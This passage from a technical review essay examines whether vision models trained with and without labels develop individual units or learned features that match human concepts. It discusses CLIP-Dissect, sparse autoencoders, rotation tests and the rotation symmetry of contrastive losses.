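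However, the evidence for the weaker organisation is thin. The researchers judged it largely by looking at the maps, and the colours came from the label of the whole photograph, so a cluster of grass patches could count as "animal". The compression also distorted distances much more in the classifier's late layers than in the other models, and repeated runs on those layers gave less consistent results. The researchers say they trust the clusters in those layers less. Some of the apparent disorder could therefore come from the method.

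### Dimensions shared by 162 models

Four models are too few to separate the effect of training from the peculiarities of one network. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 162 models, including classifiers, self-supervised models and image-text models. It compared the activity in each model's second-to-last layer in response to 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object.

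Units in different models don't correspond to one another, so the researchers described each model by how similar it makes every pair of photographs. They then broke the table of similarities $S$ into 50 dimensions by finding the non-negative matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert S - WW^\top \rVert^2$$

Each column of $W$ is one dimension and gives every photograph a weight of zero or more. Two photographs count as similar if they have high weights on the same dimensions. A dimension might, for example, have high weights for photographs of food and weights near zero for all others. The researchers measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. They also asked online raters to describe 1,059 of the dimensions, each from the 64 photographs with the highest weights on it.

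Dimensions that reappeared in many models were much easier to interpret. Raters found no common theme in 78 per cent of the least widely shared dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most widely shared. Eighty per cent of the most widely shared dimensions grouped photographs by an object or idea, either alone or together with visual appearance. Neither the training objective nor the network's design, training data, size or accuracy explained which dimensions became common.

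Compared with the cluster maps, this is better evidence that training with and without labels can lead to similar concepts. But even the most widely shared dimension scored only 0.54 for consistency across models, where 1 would mean a perfect match in every model. The dimensions specific to one model, which raters mostly couldn't interpret, accounted for as much of that model's similarities as the shared ones. The decomposition also allows no negative weights, so it favours dimensions that group one kind of thing, which may make the models look more orderly than they are.

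Like clusters, these dimensions don't depend on how the layer's coordinates are rotated. Neither Vielhaben and colleagues nor Mahner and colleagues measured raw units, so their results can't show how much a count of aligned units leaves out. Researchers have to score both units and an alternative in the same layer to measure that.

### Learned features compared with raw units

The features of a sparse autoencoder provide such an alternative. The common "TopK" version turns a layer's activity $x$ into a list of feature activities $z$ and then reconstructs $x$ from the list:

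$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the offset $b$ to make the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction in the layer, and there can be many more features than units. In the two-unit example, an autoencoder with three features and $k = 1$ could learn one direction each for dogs, beaches and lamps, but a dog on a beach would still activate the lamp feature.

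*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applied this method to every layer of three transformers: a supervised ViT-B/16, CLIP's ViT-B/16 and a DINOv2 model of similar size. The researchers trained the autoencoders on ImageNet photographs, and some had more than 3,000 features for a layer with 768 coordinates. They accepted an autoencoder if its reconstruction error was below 15 per cent, so the features can leave out some of what the layer represents.

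The researchers sampled 640 visualisations per layer, some of features and some of raw units. Each showed the images and patches with the strongest responses, along with information about the associated classes. The researchers and 16 students with no background in the field rated whether each visualisation was interpretable, without knowing whether it showed a feature or a unit. They answered "yes" (1), "maybe" (0.5) or "no" (0). Both groups gave features significantly higher average scores than units in every layer.

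This is the most direct evidence that looking at single units misses recognisable content. But *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports average scores by layer, without saying which of the three models the samples came from or scoring the models separately. The ratings therefore can't show whether features have a larger advantage over units in models trained without labels.

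The choice of units also matters. The autoencoders worked on the output of each block, so the raw units were presumably the coordinates of that output. The features might have a smaller advantage over the hidden units of the MLP, which are more like convolutional channels.

A high rating doesn't necessarily mean a feature matches a concept, either. Raters saw only the strongest responses, and some clear features respond to things like a fixed position in the image. One feature in the supervised model's first layer responds to L-shaped corners only when they fit neatly inside one patch of the transformer's grid. People can understand this feature, but few would call what it detects a concept.

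The researchers then described 200 features in each layer they annotated, about 6,600 in total, and sorted them into types such as colour, texture, object and position. The proportions of these types were similar in the supervised model, DINOv2 and CLIP, so training with or without labels seems to make little difference to the general kinds of feature a layer contains. But types this broad could hide finer differences. If one model had features for individual dog breeds and another had only a feature for "dog", all of these would count as object features.

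At least in the supervised model, some features affect the output. ImageNet's photographs of freight cars often include graffiti, so a classifier can mistake graffiti for evidence of a freight car. The researchers removed one misleading feature of this kind for each of seven classes. The model's score for distinguishing photographs of the class from photographs that showed only the misleading object rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance, and its overall accuracy hardly changed. Removing features tests their effect on the output, which ratings don't, but the researchers didn't remove single raw units for comparison.

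An autoencoder is also a trained network, so its features may partly reflect its own settings and training images. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* cites work showing that autoencoders can learn different features from the same data. A count of features would therefore depend on the autoencoder as well as on the image encoder, whereas the raw units are part of the image encoder.

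### Mixed units in supervised classifiers

Supervised classifiers have polysemantic units too. In Bau and colleagues' scene classifier, human raters couldn't describe a meaning for 62 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer. If counting units understates the concepts represented in classifiers as much as in self-supervised models, the comparison between them stays the same.

Counting directions instead of single units changes the comparison only if the gap between the two counts is larger in models trained without labels. Suppose a classifier has units for 60 concepts and directions for 90, while a self-supervised model has units for 40 and directions for 70. Looking only at units misses 30 concepts in each model, and the classifier leads by 20 on both counts. If the self-supervised model had directions for 90 concepts instead, its lower unit count would be misleading, because both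 models would represent the same number of concepts.

The results so far for convolutional networks count against this view. Dai and colleagues found more detector units in a MoCo v2 ResNet-50 than in a classifier of the same design. If counting units missed more of what MoCo v2 represents than of what the classifier represents, a measure of the whole layer should favour MoCo v2 even more. Yet the reverse-probing score from Laina and colleagues puts it 14 points behind the classifier. Some of that deficit arises because the score uses ImageNet's own classes, and the two studies used different concepts and photographs. Still, they give no sign that counting units misses more in MoCo v2 than in the classifier.

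For transformers, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* compares all three kinds of training, though it measures how much the models use units and features, not how well these match concepts. For each of 1,500 ImageNet photographs, the researchers selected the units or features that contributed most to the score for a class. They then measured "faithfulness", the share of that score that remained when the model kept only the selected ones, and averaged the results over selections of different sizes. They estimated each contribution from gradients, which are noisy in vision transformers, and then repeated the estimate with a correction for the noise.

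| Model | Units, without correction (%) | Features, without correction (%) | Gap (points) | Units, with correction (%) | Features, with correction (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 26.3 | 74.2 | 47.9 | 61.4 | 94.1 | 32.7 |
| DINOv2 | 26.7 | 64.1 | 37.4 | 42.8 | 85.1 | 42.3 |
| CLIP | 30.2 | 52.2 | 22.0 | 32.4 | 82.3 | 49.9 |

With the correction, the gap between units and features is smallest in the supervised model, as the view predicts, but the order reverses without it. The corrected figures deserve more weight because the uncorrected method did hardly better than a random selection of units, which keeps about 25 per cent of the score. But the gap is almost the same across models on a second measure, which removes the selected units or features and records how much of the score is lost. Even with the correction, that gap is 5.4 points for both the supervised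 model and DINOv2, and 4.3 for CLIP.

The larger faithfulness gap in DINOv2 may also have little to do with how it represents concepts. The supervised model was trained to predict ImageNet's classes, so its last layers could adapt to produce class scores from relatively few units. DINOv2 needs an added classifier, which can use any number of units. The two models also differ in their training photographs and patch size, and the comparison includes only one model of each kind.

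## How concepts are spread across layers in vision transformers trained in different ways

The comparison of MoCo v2 with a classifier covered only the last stage of a convolutional network. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski and colleagues used one procedure to label individual units in every block of four vision transformers: a supervised classifier, DINOv2, MAE and CLIP. The models have the same number of blocks and the same width. The study is probably the most direct comparison so far between units trained with and without labels, but its results depend a good deal on how the procedure works.

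### How CLIP-Dissect chooses a word for a unit

Oikarinen and Weng (2022) introduced the procedure in *CLIP-Dissect*. It is a form of neuron labelling, the automatic assignment of a word or phrase to a unit from the images that activate it. Network Dissection needs images in which people have outlined every concept. CLIP-Dissect needs only unlabelled images and a list of words, because it uses CLIP to judge how well each word fits each image. For a unit $k$, it has five steps:

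1. Pass every probe image through CLIP's image encoder and every candidate word through its text encoder. Multiplying the embeddings gives a matrix of similarities, $P_{i,m} = I_i \cdot T_m$, for image $i$ and word $m$. A softmax over each row turns these into $p(m \mid i)$, the probability that CLIP would pick word $m$ for image $i$ out of the whole list.
2. Run the same images through the network under study and record one number per image for the unit. For a convolutional channel, this is the average of its activation map.
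3. Take the 100 images with the highest numbers. Give each a weight $w_i$, the assumed probability that it really is an example of what the unit responds to. The weight falls evenly from 0.998 for the top image to 0.97 for the hundredth.
4. For every word, combine the 100 images into one measure of fit:

$$q_k(m) = \prod_{i=1}^{100} \big[1 - w_i\,(1 - p(m \mid i))\big]$$

5. Compare this with the same word's average fit across all units $j$ in the layer, and label the unit with the word that has the highest score:

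$$s_k(m) = \log \frac{q_k(m)}{\mathrm{average}_j\; q_j(m)}$$

The score is a soft version of pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two things occur together than chance would predict. It is soft because the weights are below 1, so a single image that doesn't fit the word at all can't reduce $q_k$ to zero. Such an image multiplies $q_k$ by 0.002 if it is the unit's top image and by 0.03 if it ranks hundredth. Dividing by the layer's average penalises words such as "photo" that suit every unit's images.

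Because of the division, a unit's score also depends on the other units in its layer. If many of them respond to green, the layer's average for "green" is high, and each green unit scores lower than it would if it were the only one. The scores are also small. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.17 means the word's $q_k$ is about 19 per cent higher than the layer's average.

Such margins are still somewhat informative. Oikarinen and Weng sampled 50 random units from each of five layers in two convolutional classifiers, and two raters judged whether the word chosen for each unit matched the ten images that most activated it. Counting "maybe" as half a match, the words matched for 65.5 per cent of the units. The figure was 75 per cent for units with scores above 0.16 and 53 per cent for the rest. In a larger online study, people rated the words 3.57 on average on a five-point scale, compared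 with 2.61 for words picked at random.

A label describes only a unit's strongest responses. When Oikarinen and Weng sampled images from the top 1 or 5 per cent of a unit's responses, many were only loosely related to the label, though labels for colour units fit better. CLIP-Dissect also ignores where in the image a unit responds. It labelled a unit that probably detects stripes "zebra" and one that probably detects blue "underwater", and it missed a unit for white backgrounds.

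The method can assign words to things that no probe image shows. Using only CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures without any birds, it found the right species for 22 of the 59 bird outputs of an ImageNet classifier. This is impressive for output units, whose meaning is known, but it is a reason for caution in hidden layers, where a label may reflect CLIP's associations more than the contents of the images.

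### The shift from colours to objects

Dorszewski and colleagues labelled units using the 20,000 most common English words and 113,305 probe images, which comprised ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs and all of Broden. Their units are the 768 outputs of each block's MLP, not its hidden units. No nonlinearity is applied to these outputs, so they may have no preferred axes. A unit kept its label only if its score was above the mean for its layer. With help from ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, they sorted the 1,450 different words that remained into nine categories, including colours, textures and materials, objects and machines, natural elements and organisms, and activities.

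In all four transformers, colours were the main category in the first block and had almost vanished by the last. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle blocks. Objects and organisms had a small share at first but dominated the late blocks. Bau and colleagues had found a similar order in convolutional classifiers, whose early layers can only cover small patches of the image. A transformer's attention can combine information from the whole image even in the first block, so its design doesn't impose the order. Labels aren't necessary for it either, since DINOv2 and MAE train without them and show the same order.

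The number of distinct concepts rose from fewer than 100 in the early blocks to around twice as many in the late ones. The early blocks had about as many labelled units as the late ones, but far more of those units shared a label. In the first block of the supervised model, 19 units had the label "green", whereas a label in the late blocks usually appeared once or twice. The supervised model tended to have the most distinct concepts and MAE the fewest. In DINOv2, the count fell slightly over the early blocks and then jumped in the last block.

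| Model | Average threshold | Average number of labelled units per block (of 768) | Categories that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.17 | 317 | Organisms and other natural things in late blocks |
| DINOv2 | 0.21 | 323 | Places and activities in middle blocks, natural things in late blocks, a steep rise in objects in the last |
| CLIP | 0.17 | 309 | Objects in most blocks, activities in late blocks (about 25 per cent) |
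| MAE | 0.17 | 331 | Textures and materials in middle blocks (almost half) |

DINOv2 also differed in the complexity of the images that activated its units. Dorszewski and colleagues used a network trained on human ratings of visual complexity to score the five images that most activated each unit. Complexity rose with depth in the other three models, but in DINOv2 it peaked in the middle blocks, dipped, and rose again at the end.

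The researchers suggest that CLIP has so many activity units because captions often describe what people are doing. MAE's texture units fit its task of predicting missing pixels, and some units in its last block still responded most strongly to simple textures.

### What the counts leave open

The study can't show which model has the most units that match a concept, because it sets the threshold at each layer's own mean score. In every model, between 40 and 43 per cent of units pass on average. If training with labels had raised every score in the classifier by the same amount, the threshold would have risen too, and the same number of units would have passed.

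The ranking by distinct concepts also depends on this choice of threshold. DINOv2's units had higher scores overall, so their threshold was about 0.21, compared with 0.17 for the other models. Dorszewski and colleagues acknowledge that with one fixed threshold, DINOv2 would stand out for having more concepts. That would undercut the supervised model's lead, which is the result most favourable to labels. They think DINOv2's higher scores may mean that its units are more specialised. Since every score is relative to the rest of the layer, the scores could also be higher because DINOv2's units differ more from one another.

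The number of distinct concepts increases with depth partly because of the vocabulary. Only 45 of the 1,450 words name colours, while 449 name objects or machines and 254 name natural things. A layer's 150 colour units can therefore have at most 45 different labels, whereas 150 object units could all have different ones. Early blocks would seem less varied than late ones even if each of their colour units were tuned to a different shade.

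CLIP supplies the labels and is also one of the models tested. This could give it an advantage, because its units may group images the same way the labeling model does. Any such advantage must be modest, since CLIP's scores were no higher than the supervised model's or MAE's. MAE may be at a disadvantage, because CLIP-Dissect has trouble with low-level patterns and MAE has the most units for textures.

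### Differences in training data

The four models learned from different images, although Dorszewski and colleagues write that they "only differ in their pretraining strategy". The supervised model used ImageNet-21k, the full version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. DINOv2 used a selected set of web images, and CLIP used web images with captions. Kaiming He and colleagues trained MAE on the smaller ImageNet of 1,000 classes.

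The training images alone could explain some of the differences between categories. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include 118 dog breeds and 59 kinds of bird, and Oquab and colleagues used ImageNet to select images for DINOv2, so it is unsurprising that the supervised model and DINOv2 both have many units for natural things in their late layers. CLIP's activity units may come from web photographs of people doing things as much as from captions that name the activities.

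The supervised model and MAE have the most similar training data, since both learned from ImageNet photographs. The supervised model has more distinct concepts and fewer texture units than MAE. But ImageNet-21k is about ten times the size of the 1,000-class version and much more varied, so labels aren't the only difference between the two models. The study also uses only one pretrained model for each kind of training.

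Dorszewski and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a new task. They fine-tuned the supervised model, DINOv2 and CLIP on two labelled datasets, one of 200 bird species and one of microscope images of eight types of blood cell. On average, the number of distinct concepts in the late blocks fell. After training on blood cells, a larger share of units responded to colours and textures, and a smaller share to objects, organisms and activities. After training on birds, the share of units responding to colours rose, but the share responding to organisms rose only a little.

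The models differed despite that small average. Training on birds greatly increased the share of organism units in CLIP's late blocks but hardly changed it in the supervised model or DINOv2. DINOv2's categories changed least of all, yet it named the birds most accurately, at 87 per cent, compared with 84 for the supervised model and 80 for CLIP. Its units apparently suited the task already, although its original training had used no labels.

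The extra labels therefore reduced the variety of concepts. This fits Bau and colleagues' idea that units come to represent what the training task requires, since distinguishing eight cell types requires few concepts. The result doesn't show what a large and varied set of labels would do, and fine-tuning changed the pictures as well as the labels.

### Human descriptions of DINO's units

For *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) collected descriptions of about 20,000 units in seven networks without using CLIP. For each unit, three online workers saw the 15 images that activated it most, with the regions of strongest response highlighted, and described what those regions showed. The researchers used these descriptions to train MILAN, a program that describes units automatically.

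One of the networks is DINO, with 100 units from the MLP of each of its 12 blocks. A worker described one unit in the second block as "vertical white and blue lines". Descriptions from the ninth and tenth blocks include "headlights", "peacock tail feathers" and "hands of a person", as well as "sign or monument, keyboard" for a unit that seems polysemantic.

The table compares DINO with the two classifiers in the collection that were also trained on ImageNet. Agreement is the average similarity in meaning between different workers' descriptions of the same unit, measured automatically with BERTScore.

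| Network | Agreement | Adjectives, first layer (%) | Adjectives, last layer (%) | Nouns, first layer (%) | Nouns, last layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, labels | 0.25 | 24.3 | 10.2 | 37.5 | 46.0 |
| ResNet-152, labels | 0.21 | 11.8 | 8.6 | 43.8 | 47.8 |
| DINO, no labels | 0.23 | 12.7 | 7.5 | 45.7 | 52.4 |

The workers agreed roughly as much on DINO's units as on the classifiers' units, so DINO's don't seem harder to describe. In all three networks, descriptions of the last layer have fewer adjectives and more nouns than those of the first, which fits a shift from colours to things. In DINO, the share of adjectives drops from 12.7 to 6.2 per cent within the first three blocks, then shows no steady trend.

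The workers' descriptions do not show variety doubling with depth. For the same number of units, the workers used 320 different words in DINO's first block and 294 in its last, with a maximum of 377 in between. Late descriptions are shorter, averaging 3.3 words compared with 4.4, so the word count somewhat understates their variety. Different workers may also use different words for the same thing, so counting words measures the number of concepts only roughly. Still, the result is another reason to suspect that CLIP-Dissect's one-word labels exaggerate the increase.

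These annotations can't show whether labels matter, because both classifier designs are convolutional and any difference from DINO could come from the architecture. The workers also had to describe every unit, so the collection has no threshold for deciding which units match a concept. Hernandez and colleagues released the data, so anyone could count the DINO units for which all three workers named the same thing. To isolate the effect of labels, someone would have to collect the same kind of descriptions for a supervised transformer trained on the same photographs.

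### Connections between layers

Two models could have similar concepts in each layer but build late concepts from early ones in different ways. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, compared how concepts are connected across layers in CLIP, DINO and a supervised ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet. They used cross-layer transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders. A transcoder turns the input of each block's MLP into a few active features, then reconstructs the MLP's output using the features from that block and all earlier ones.

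The weight of the connection from a feature $s$ to a feature $t$ in a later block is

$$\hat{w}_{s \to t} = \Pr(a_s > 0 \text{ and } a_t > 0)\;\Big\langle \sum_{l} d_s^{\,l},\; e_t \Big\rangle$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the features' activities, $d_s^{\,l}$ is the vector that $s$ adds at block $l$, and $e_t$ is the direction that activates $t$. The sum covers the blocks between the two features. The connection is strong if what $s$ adds tends to activate $t$, and if the two are often active together.

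Chen, Li and Peng added up the weights between blocks and found that CLIP had dense connections among its deep blocks and relatively weak ones in the middle. DINO's strongest connections ran between shallow and middle blocks, whose features represented things like colours and textures. In the supervised model, most connections ran between neighbouring blocks, and a "cat" feature had already appeared by layer 8. The researchers link these patterns to what each model is good at. For example, they think DINO's focus on low-level concepts explains why it does well at tasks that need an answer for every part of the image, such as outlining objects. They didn't test these explanations by changing the connections.

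They did test whether the connections identify features that the models use. For each of 50 ImageNet classes, they replaced the ten most strongly connected upstream features with their average values. Accuracy fell from 60 to 22 per cent in CLIP, from 70 to 44 in the supervised model, and from 76 to 62 in DINO. Removing random features lowered accuracy by three or four points in DINO and the supervised model and raised it by six in CLIP.

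DINO's smaller loss could mean that it spreads the information for a class over more features. But the researchers chose the transcoder's settings using a CLIP model and applied them unchanged to the other two, so the method may have found DINO's important features less well. The comparison is also weak evidence about single units, because its features are learned combinations of coordinates. DINO's emphasis on early connections is hard to reconcile with the late jump in concepts that Dorszewski and colleagues found in DINOv2, although the two models had different training data and the two studies measured different things.

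### Single coordinates in DINOv2 and a classifier

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, tested raw coordinates directly, without a labelling program or learned features. They ran DINOv2 and a supervised transformer of the same width on 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs. From the final class token they kept only the sign of each of the 768 coordinates. The score of a coordinate for a concept is

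$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_{\text{concept}} - p_{\text{other}} \rvert$$

where $p_{\text{concept}}$ is the share of the concept's photographs in which the coordinate is positive, and $p_{\text{other}}$ is the same share for all other photographs. A score of 0.5 means no relation, and 1 means that the sign separates the two groups perfectly. The researchers counted a concept as detected if any coordinate scored above 0.70.

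| Concept | Photographs | Best score, DINOv2 | Best score, supervised | Coordinates above 0.70, DINOv2 | Coordinates above 0.70, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primate | 18 | 0.819 | 0.808 | 30 | 107 |
| Cat | 13 | 0.780 | 0.807 | 26 | 48 |
| Insect | 20 | 0.760 | 0.779 | 6 | 36 |
| Furniture | 12 | 0.749 | 0.729 | 2 | 6 |
| Fish | 16 | 0.741 | 0.765 | 10 | 39 |
| Flower | 11 | 0.736 | 0.759 | 9 | 29 |
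| Musical instrument | 20 | 0.721 | 0.802 | 5 | 14 |
| Reptile | 34 | 0.719 | 0.748 | 1 | 12 |
| Bird | 38 | 0.701 | 0.744 | 1 | 8 |
| Food | 46 | 0.697 | 0.679 | 0 | 0 |
| Vehicle | 33 | 0.667 | 0.737 | 0 | 3 |
| Dog | 118 | 0.666 | 0.758 | 0 | 8 |

The supervised model has at least one coordinate that scores above 0.70 for 11 of the 12 concepts, and DINOv2 has one for 9. DINOv2's best coordinate scores higher than the supervised model's for primates, furniture and food, but by at most 0.02. The models differ more in the number of coordinates per concept than in their best scores. Nalagatla and colleagues report a median of 12 coordinates per concept for the supervised model and 5 for DINOv2, although the medians of the counts in their table are 13 and 3.5.

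A coordinate that scores above 0.70 is not necessarily a concept detector in the usual sense. For example, a coordinate that is positive for 70 per cent of cat photographs and 30 per cent of the others scores 0.70. If 13 of 1,000 photographs showed cats, only about 3 per cent of the photographs for which the coordinate is positive would show a cat.

Some of the results could also be chance, because several concepts have so few photographs. If each sign were a coin toss, a coordinate would have the same sign in at least ten of the 11 flower photographs, enough to exceed 0.70, about 1.2 per cent of the time. About nine of the 768 coordinates would then pass by chance, and nine pass in DINOv2. For furniture, chance would produce about five, compared with two in DINOv2 and six in the supervised model. Without these two concepts, the totals are seven out of ten for DINOv2 and nine out of ten for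 the supervised model, so the gap remains. The supervised model is clearly ahead on dogs, which provide the most reliable comparison because they have 118 photographs.

In the block before the final one, both models had a coordinate above 0.70 for each of the 12 concepts, and all 12 also passed a check against chance. DINOv2 may therefore have fewer detected concepts than the classifier only in the final block, where the classifier's training acts most directly on the coordinates.

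Nalagatla and colleagues conclude that labels sharpen the structure but don't create it. Their comparison isn't a clean test of supervision, although they say that "the only difference is the training objective". The supervised model learned from the 1,000-class ImageNet, while DINOv2 learned from its own web images and a larger DINOv2 model. The 12 concepts are also groups of ImageNet classes, which the supervised model had learned to recognise.

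The researchers also combined 50 coordinates into an animal detector. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random animal photograph above a random photograph of something else, was 0.831 for DINOv2 and 0.977 for the supervised model. Logistic regression, a linear probe that can weight every coordinate, reached 0.931 and 0.978, apparently on the same task. The gap between the models was about two thirds smaller with logistic regression, which suggests that DINOv2 spreads information about animals over more coordinates than the supervised model does.

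A small nonlinear network improved on the logistic regression by at most 0.007. Logistic regression already combines all the coordinates, so this result doesn't show that each one can be read on its own, although Nalagatla and colleagues take it as evidence that it can.

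## Whether a training objective favours individual units

If DINOv2 spreads information about animals over more coordinates than a classifier does, its training objective may be the reason. Some losses might be lower when each concept has its own unit, while others might not depend on how concepts are arranged across units. Rotating a layer's coordinates helps distinguish these cases because it changes every unit but preserves the layer's information.

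### Rotating a trained layer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had found single units no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. Bau and colleagues used rotation to test this claim. If it were true, rotating a layer would change which concepts have detectors but not how many do.

"Network Dissection" multiplied the activations of the 256 conv5 units in an AlexNet trained on Places205 by a random rotation matrix $Q$, so that each new coordinate was a weighted sum of all 256 units. The rotated layer had 80 per cent fewer unique detectors than the original. Partial rotations also reduced the number, and larger ones reduced it more.

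The rotated layer is just as useful for classification. If $f(x)$ is the original layer, $r = Qf(x)$ is the rotated one and $g$ is the rest of the network, then

$$g(Q^\top r) = g(Q^\top Q f(x)) = g(f(x))$$

Applying $Q^\top$ to the rotated layer undoes the rotation, so a network that does this first gives exactly the same outputs as before. The detectors in this classifier are axis-aligned, but its accuracy doesn't depend on that alignment.

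However, the experiment compared the learned axes only with random rotations of them, so some other rotation could still match concepts better than the units do. It also used only a supervised network. No one seems to have published the same test on a self-supervised one, so we don't know whether labels affected the result.

### The rotation symmetry of contrastive losses

Wang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect less alignment in contrastive networks. InfoNCE and similar losses depend on the embeddings only through inner products, $f(x)^\top f(x')$. If a rotation $R$ acts on every embedding, then

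$$(Rf(x))^\top (Rf(x')) = f(x)^\top R^\top R f(x') = f(x)^\top f(x')$$

because $R^\top R$ is the identity matrix. Every inner product stays the same, so the loss does too. If $f$ minimises the loss, so does $Rf$.

The table shows an invented embedding with two coordinates, before and after a rotation by 45 degrees.

| The picture shows | Original embedding | Rotated embedding |
|---|---|---|
| A dog | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
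| A beach | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| A dog on a beach | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) |

In the original embedding, the first coordinate tracks dogs and the second tracks beaches. After the rotation, the second coordinate is as high for a dog as for a beach, and the first is zero for the dog on a beach. But the dog and the beach still have a similarity of 0, and each still has a similarity of 0.71 with the dog on a beach. Because the similarities are unchanged, the loss does not favour the original embedding.

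In the SimCLR networks that Wang and colleagues trained, the features resembled the rotated version. Hardly any feature values were zero, and the images that most activated a coordinate often came from different classes, such as deer and aeroplanes.

The symmetry comes from the measure of similarity, so contrastive training doesn't always have it. Matthes, Han and Shen (2023), in *Towards a Unified Framework of Contrastive Learning for Disentangled Representations*, studied losses based on distances of the form

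$$d(z, z') = \sum_i |z_i - z'_i|^\beta$$

With $\beta = 2$, this is the squared Euclidean distance, which doesn't change under rotation. With $\beta = 1$, the distance between the dog and the beach is 2 in the original embedding but 1.41 in the rotated one, so the loss can distinguish the two embeddings. They proved that for any positive $\beta$ except 2, the best solution gives each underlying factor of the data its own coordinate, apart from changes of order, sign and scale. The proof assumes that the factors of matching pairs differ in the way the chosen distance implies.

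In a simple test on artificial data with ten factors and $\beta = 1$, the coordinates learned with InfoNCE had an average correlation of 0.999 with the true factors. Photographs may not meet the proof's assumption as closely, and SimCLR, MoCo and CLIP use cosine similarity, which does not change when the embeddings are rotated together.

### Making the embedding non-negative

Wang and colleagues propose removing the symmetry by ending the head with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The rotated embedding in the table is then impossible, because it contains −0.71. If a dog is at (1, 0) and a beach at (0, 1), swapping the coordinates is the only rearrangement that keeps all the values non-negative.

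Requiring embedding values to be non-negative ties concepts to individual units only if some pictures show one thing alone. If every picture were a mixture, with a two-dimensional embedding between 30 and 60 degrees from the first axis, all the embeddings could rotate by up to 30 degrees in either direction without any value becoming negative.

The researchers' theorem assumes that images belong to hidden "latent classes" and that matching views are independent examples of the same latent class. In the best solution, each coordinate is proportional to the probability that the image belongs to one latent class. This solution is unique, apart from the order of the coordinates, if every latent class has at least one image that belongs to it alone. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the trained network met this condition only approximately. About 70 per cent of the images activated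 fewer than 20 coordinates, but none activated fewer than two.

The latent classes also needn't be human concepts. They could be particular types of car or, in the extreme case, each original photograph could be its own latent class. The theorem therefore guarantees coordinates that match whatever groups the pairing of views creates.

The next table compares ordinary and non-negative SimCLR on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The separability score estimates how much information a coordinate adds about an image beyond what the other coordinates carry.

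| Measure | Ordinary | Non-negative |
|---|---|---|
| Separability of the top 10 coordinates (× 100) | 0.79 | 5.93 |
| Separability of the top 100 coordinates (× 100) | 0.69 | 3.87 |
| Separability of all coordinates (× 100) | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Linear-probe accuracy, all 2,048 coordinates (%) | 66.8 | 68.9 |
| Linear-probe accuracy, 512 random coordinates (%) | 66.2 | 64.3 |
| Linear-probe accuracy, 512 most active coordinates (%) | 66.5 | 68.9 |

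Discarding a random three quarters of the coordinates hardly affects the ordinary network, which suggests that each piece of information is spread over many coordinates. The non-negative network loses 4.6 points if the remaining quarter is chosen at random, but nothing if it consists of the most active coordinates.

In the non-negative networks, about 90 per cent of the coordinates were zero for any given image, compared with almost none in the ordinary networks. Some of this follows from the ReLU itself. If ordinary embeddings are positive and negative about equally often, a ReLU would set about half of the values to zero without changing what the network had learned.

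Class consistency, the share of the images activating a coordinate that come from its most common class, also rose. This measure favours sparse coordinates, since one that is active for nearly every image can't match a single class. But the images with the highest values on each coordinate also came mostly from one class, which is better evidence that the alignment improved.

A penalty on the absolute size of the activations also removes the symmetry, because the sum of absolute values changes under rotation. On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered linear-probe accuracy from 88.0 to 87.2 per cent, while the non-negative version reached 88.6. The penalty made only 0.03 per cent of values zero, compared with about 70 per cent for the non-negative version, though this count excluded small values above 0.00001.

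### Unique axes without matching concepts

A loss can also fix the axes in a way that doesn't match concepts. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Identifiable Contrastive Learning with Automatic Feature Importance Discovery*, propose tri-factor contrastive learning, which replaces the inner product with

$$z^\top S z' = \sum_i s_i z_i z'_i$$

Here $S$ is a diagonal matrix of learned importances $s_i$, one for each coordinate. A second term in the loss keeps the coordinates uncorrelated and equal in size. An embedding rotated by $R$ would need the matrix $RSR^\top$ to give the same similarities, and that matrix usually isn't diagonal. If the importances all differ, the best solution is therefore unique apart from the sign of each coordinate.

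They illustrated this by factorising a random 5,000 by 3,000 matrix, which stood in for the pairings between views. Ten solutions of the ordinary problem were 101.8 apart on average, while ten solutions of the new one were identical. They computed these solutions exactly, so the test confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how close a trained network comes to the exact solution.

The unique axes are the singular vectors of a matrix that records how often any two views form a pair. Suppose the data has equal numbers of dog and beach pictures, and views from the two groups rarely form pairs. One singular vector has the same value for every picture, and the other is positive for dogs and negative for beaches. Apart from scale and order, these are the coordinates of the dog and the beach in the rotated embedding. Tri-factor learning would produce those axes, whereas non-negative learning would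 produce axes close to the original ones. Coordinates can therefore be the same in every training run even when none of them corresponds to a single concept.

On ImageNet-100, the most important coordinates grouped images with similar content, while the least important ones didn't. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues got higher linear-probe accuracy from the 20 most important coordinates than from 20 random coordinates of an ordinary contrastive network. This shows that coordinates with high importance are useful, but a useful coordinate can still combine several concepts.

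### Classifiers have the same freedom

The symmetry would help to explain a difference between contrastive networks and classifiers only if classifiers lacked it. They don't. A classifier computes its score for class $c$ as $w_c^\top f(x)$, where $w_c$ is a learned weight vector. If the layer and the weights rotate together, then

$$(Rw_c)^\top (Rf(x)) = w_c^\top f(x)$$

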